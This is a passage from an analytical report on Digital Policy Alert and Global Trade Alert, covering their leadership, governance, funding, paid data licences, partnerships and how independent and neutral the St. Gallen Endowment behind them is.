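Global Trade Alert (2026) announced the same kind of connection on 17 March, in nearly the same words. Both services were free during a trial period, with paid subscriptions to follow in April, so they were evidently a joint project of the foundation. One of GTA's examples was a question about trade defence investigations against China. The answer listed 426 measures since 2023, all but one of which GTA classified as harmful.

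DPA's users cannot expect quite the same kind of answer, because its records do not include such a verdict. Claude could still try to judge a law from its text, but no DPA analyst would have checked that judgement.

Users can follow the links to confirm that each cited measure is real. The links do not help users spot measures that the search missed, or totals in which events and interventions are confused, as they were in DPA's own launch email. It is safer to check any count against the filters on the website.

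### Use by others

Evidence that outsiders rely on the data is much stronger for GTA than for DPA. By the end of May 2022, about 2,860 entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, used or mentioned GTA. The University of St.Gallen also cited a 2016 judgement by the International Monetary Fund that GTA had the most comprehensive coverage of measures that restrict or liberalise trade. Both pieces of evidence predate most of DPA's growth.

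There are more signs of interest in DPA itself than of its use. Alongside the joint report, Evenett and Fritz published interviews about fragmentation with three trade specialists, including Jake Colvin, president of the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association. In December 2023, DPA held a 90-minute session at eWeek, a conference run by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Digital Watch's *The State of Digital Fragmentation (Digital Policy Alert)* (2023), a machine-generated summary, records concern in the audience that the split between the United States and China could become a digital Cold War. The session gave DPA a platform, but it does not show that UNCTAD used DPA's records in its own work.

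## Who runs it, who pays for it and how independent it is

Johannes Fritz is chief executive of the St. Gallen Endowment and managing director of Digital Policy Alert. He is an economist with a doctorate from the University of St. Gallen. According to ProMarket's *Johannes Fritz*, he also trained in computational text analysis and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. He lectures on economic history, economic thought and digital trade at the universities of Bern, Fribourg and Oxford, according to the OECD's *Johannes Fritz*.

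The associate director, Tommaso Giardini, has a master's degree in law and economics from St. Gallen, where he co-founded a student law clinic, according to the University of Zurich's *Tommaso Giardini*. He and Fritz wrote the tracker's handbook, so DPA's two managers also set its method.

Digital Policy Alert names nobody else in its description of itself and does not give the size of the team. Between June 2022 and April 2026 the database grew by about 440 events a month, or about 20 per working day, and DPA promises that its staff personally review each new regulation. Fritz and Giardini could hardly do that alone, so unnamed analysts must do most of it. Users cannot tell which languages these analysts read, which matters because the sources are official documents from more than 50 jurisdictions.

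The foundation's board oversees the managers. The Swiss register entries on graph.swiss, the latest from April 2024, still list Thomas Schmidheiny as chairman and Evenett and Andreas Kirchschläger as members. Manuel Ammann, who became the university's president in February 2024, has replaced Bernhard Ehrenzeller as vice-chairman, and the economist Reto Föllmi has joined the board.

Evenett belongs to both the board and the management, so he helps supervise work he also helps run. Any two people with signing authority can sign for the foundation, and Evenett and Fritz both have it. Fritz is not on the board, so the two men who created DPA can sign a contract without a second board member, although internal rules may require wider approval.

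### The partnership with IMD

On 27 May 2024 the Endowment signed a partnership with IMD, a business school in Lausanne that Evenett was due to join as a professor of economics on 1 August. IMD promised the Endowment access to its business education resources and global network (IMD, 2024). In return, IMD's president, Jean-François Manzoni, hoped to use the Endowment's data on trade, digital regulation and industrial policy to work out what government decisions mean for companies and policymakers. The announcement did not mention money or name any joint projects.

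The partnership now extends beyond Evenett. Fritz is a senior fellow at IMD, and the school's website has an author page for Tommaso Giardini, DPA's associate director.

The foundation's tie to the University of St. Gallen has weakened in daily work but remains in its formal structure. Evenett, its best-known researcher and the professor who connected the two, now works for another school, and Fritz's listed teaching posts are also elsewhere. But the university's president is still vice-chairman, and the purpose clause still commits the foundation to cooperating with the university. When the university announced the foundation in 2020, Schmidheiny promised that the research would have its home in the city for the long term, and so far the foundation's office has stayed there.

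### Gifts and donations

The Endowment began with a gift of undisclosed size. Ehrenzeller, then the university's rector, said the Endowment could not have been created without the Max Schmidheiny Foundation's support.

There is one later sign of support from the family. In *Former Federal Chancellor Walter Thurnherr becomes a permanent visiting professor at HSG* (2024), the University of St.Gallen thanked Thomas Schmidheiny for a new professorship and included the Endowment in a long list of other sponsorships. It gave no amounts or dates, so the mention of the Endowment could refer to the founding gift or to later payments.

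Members of the public can also donate. Digital Policy Alert suggests one-time, monthly or annual donations of $10 to $5,000 and asks larger donors to contact Fritz. It tells donors that their money helps the team to "maintain independence". It keeps their names confidential "unless disclosure is requested", but does not say who may request it. Confidentiality is reasonable for somebody giving $20 but harder to defend for a donor large enough to affect the budget, and DPA sets no amount above which it would publish a name.

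The Endowment does not appear to publish accounts or a list of donors. Outsiders therefore cannot work out its annual budget, how much of it goes to DPA, how much still comes from the Schmidheiny family or how much it earns from commissioned work, which its purpose clause allows. GTA was more open about at least one funder in 2009, when the British government announced that it was helping to pay for it.

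### Paid access

The Endowment's newest source of income is paid access to its data. When Digital Policy Alert (2026) announced its connection to the AI assistant Claude, it promised "professional subscriptions and enterprise licences" for April. Global Trade Alert did the same and said the income would support the foundation's monitoring work.

Global Trade Alert (GTA) followed this with its *Commercial and Distribution Licensing Framework*, dated 13 April 2026. The framework has three tiers and applies to customers whose software draws data directly from the GTA database.

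| Licence | What the customer may do | How GTA sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard internal use | Use the data inside its own organisation and cite findings in occasional client work | By the range of data and the number of users |
| Derived commercial | Use the data to produce its own scores, ratings or analysis for outsiders | The internal price times a multiplier, which depends on how central GTA is to the product |
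| Redistribution | Show outsiders recognisable GTA records | A base fee plus a charge that depends on the number of outside users |

Under GTA's tiered licences, a consultancy whose chatbot uses GTA data to produce its own risk assessment may need only a derived commercial licence. It needs a redistribution licence if the chatbot displays GTA's records or answers in enough detail to replace a visit to GTA.

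GTA sets prices in individual contracts, not in the framework. Trade associations and public-benefit research bodies can ask for adjusted terms, but GTA does not promise non-profits a discount on redistribution. One of its criteria is "mission alignment", which may only mean that the applicant serves the public, but it also gives GTA room to offer better terms to groups that share its views on trade.

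Global Trade Alert (GTA) was evidently selling data before April, because its *GTA Data — Terms of Use* (2026), in force from 1 January, provides for annual fees and refunds.

DPA appears to have no comparable public framework. It advertises packages of data on subjects such as AI governance, data protection and the taxation of digital business, but doesn't list prices. There is also no public confirmation that its paid plans began in April as announced. Given GTA's framework, the foundation probably went ahead with at least part of the scheme.

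Neither announcement mentions a charge for browsing the websites. Giardini described the tracker as free in July 2025, DPA also describes its legal analysis tool Clairk as free, and civictech.guide lists the tracker's content under an open licence. DPA plans to charge mainly for the convenience of getting answers from an AI assistant or a direct supply of data.

Still, the new income is in some tension with the part of the foundation's purpose that describes transparency about government decisions as a global public good. GTA's terms treat the structure, organisation and content of its licensed data as "valuable trade secrets" and forbid customers to share unprocessed data outside their organisations. An economist who obtained the data under these terms and disagreed with GTA's classifications could publish her totals, but might not be able to publish the records others would need to check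 them. DPA avoids this problem as long as it keeps its open licence.

### What "independent" covers

The foundation uses "independent" in two senses. In his July 2025 slides, Giardini explained the word by citing DPA's official sources and two-step review. These protect accuracy, but a database run by a government or a company could have both. The purpose clause uses the word in its ordinary sense, requiring the foundation to remain independent of every government, company, business association, civil society organisation and sponsor. It attaches the highest importance to both actual and perceived independence.

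The legal form gives the foundation's independence some protection. Nobody can withdraw a surplus, so no owner would profit from a slanted database. The clause also lets the foundation sell services only if this does not compromise its independence, and any profit must go towards its main activities. But the ban on withdrawals does not limit who can donate, and a non-profit that needs next year's donation may worry about a donor's opinion as much as a company worries about a customer's.

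DPA is separate from governments in that no ministry has a seat on the foundation's board. The vice-chairman heads the University of St. Gallen, a public university belonging to the canton, but a university is very different from a ministry or a regulator.

According to the Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana Ministry Partners Digital Policy Alert to Strengthen Digital Governance*, Ghana's communications ministry announced a partnership with DPA and the Endowment at a workshop in Accra. The partnership will provide digital policy intelligence and AI-assisted analysis of regulation, partly to support Ghana's participation in WTO discussions and an African agreement on digital trade. The announcement does not mention payment.

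Ghana is also one of the eight African countries whose policies DPA tracks, so DPA is now a partner of a government it monitors. This is less of a problem for the tracker than it would be for GTA, because DPA's entries contain no verdict that a friendly analyst could soften. The risk of bias is greater in reports and country summaries, where the team chooses what to praise or criticise. DPA could reduce most of that risk by disclosing the partnership wherever it writes about Ghana.

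DPA's strongest safeguard is its links to official sources. A user who doubts an entry can open the law or court ruling and compare it with DPA's description, without trusting the foundation or its donors. This works well for checking dates, legal status and the main content of a rule, if the user can read the language.

It works less well for anything governments do not publish. In its 2026 terms, Global Trade Alert warns customers that official sources can be ambiguous or unavailable, and that governments sometimes act through informal channels that its monitoring misses. It also acknowledges that "reasonable experts may disagree" about how to classify a measure. DPA relies on the same kind of source, and informal action probably matters at least as much in digital policy as in trade. If an official phones a platform to ask it to remove a post, DPA may have no document to find.

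Source links also cannot show what DPA has left out. Its country list does not match the OECD's profile of Fritz, which describes the Endowment as tracking policy across "the 60 largest economies", a fairly neutral way to choose countries. The list includes the small economies of Rwanda and Malta, while Chile and Colombia, which are much larger, appear to have no systematic coverage. There may be good reasons for this, such as the decision to cover the whole EU or the languages the analysts know, but DPA does not explain them, so users cannot tell whether partners, clients or donors influenced the choice.

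Funders' influence is the hardest part of its independence to check. Under the purpose clause, board members must serve only the foundation's aims, and the foundation should keep its income diversified. Without accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so. The board chairman belongs to the family behind the founding gift. This is common in charities and is not evidence that anyone has influenced an entry, but it means independence from this donor depends on the board's good conduct.

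Paid subscriptions from many small customers would make the foundation less dependent on one family, but they could also create new pressures. Global Trade Alert names Samsung, the consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the International Monetary Fund as organisations that trust it, but doesn't specify whether they pay. Large companies have strong interests in the measures that both databases record. A customer would gain more by asking for better coverage of a market where it does business than by asking DPA to falsify an entry, which anyone could compare with the source. Requests for better coverage would look innocent, but over time they could decide which countries and subjects DPA knows best.

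### Neutrality and the case for open trade

DPA calls its parent foundation "neutral". This is credible if it means that the foundation does not take sides between countries or companies, but not if it means that the foundation has no view on what governments should do.

The World Economic Forum's *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade* describes the foundation's aim as prosperity, freedom and peace "promoted by undistorted, cross-border economic activity in all its forms". The purpose clause also commits the foundation to helping to shape future reforms and to promoting policies that do not discriminate against international trade, or that limit such discrimination.

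The Max Schmidheiny Foundation, which describes itself as grounded in classical liberalism, says the Endowment "counters economic nationalism". Tech Policy Press' page *Johannes Fritz* calls the Endowment a non-profit that "champions international openness". These aims are respectable and many economists share them, but they are political positions.

This outlook seems to affect how DPA's team frames digital policy. Giardini opened his July 2025 presentation by claiming that "regulatory diversity risks fragmenting the digital economy", before showing any data. In a ProMarket article on AI rules, he and Fritz found that governments agreed on principles but carried them out differently, and warned that firms might leave whole markets rather than deal with the differences.

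That is a real drawback, especially for people in small markets, but differences between laws can also have benefits. Voters in one country may want stricter limits on facial recognition than their neighbours do, and governments can learn from one another's experiments. A consumer group could use the same records to find which countries protect their citizens least, and it might see the outlier with the strictest law as a success.

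DPA's leaders have also taken a side in an ongoing policy dispute. In June 2022 WTO members narrowly agreed to extend their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which opponents said cost poorer countries revenue. In an article on DPA's website, Evenett and Fritz supported the moratorium and called a study used by the WTO disingenuous, according to the University of St.Gallen.

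The same dispute illustrates the best defence of the database, which is that users can check its records without accepting the commentary. DPA's tracker now lists the moratorium as revoked, and someone who is glad it lapsed can use that entry as easily as Evenett can. The records also do not always support the most alarming commentary. The 2022 report on fragmentation found a good deal of overlap between data protection laws, and Giardini concluded in 2025 that trends in competition and consumer policy "span across continents".

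Record and commentary are not fully separate, however, because someone has to decide which facts go into each entry. The entry for South Korea's app-store law, for example, has no field for purpose. A user who sorts many entries like it can easily see which industries face new rules, but not how many of those rules were meant to protect children or prevent fraud.

The foundation already offers GTA customers an add-on with governments' stated motives for their interventions, including national security, climate change mitigation and digital transformation. A similar field in DPA would make the database more useful to people who care more about a digital rule's purpose than about its cost to foreign companies.
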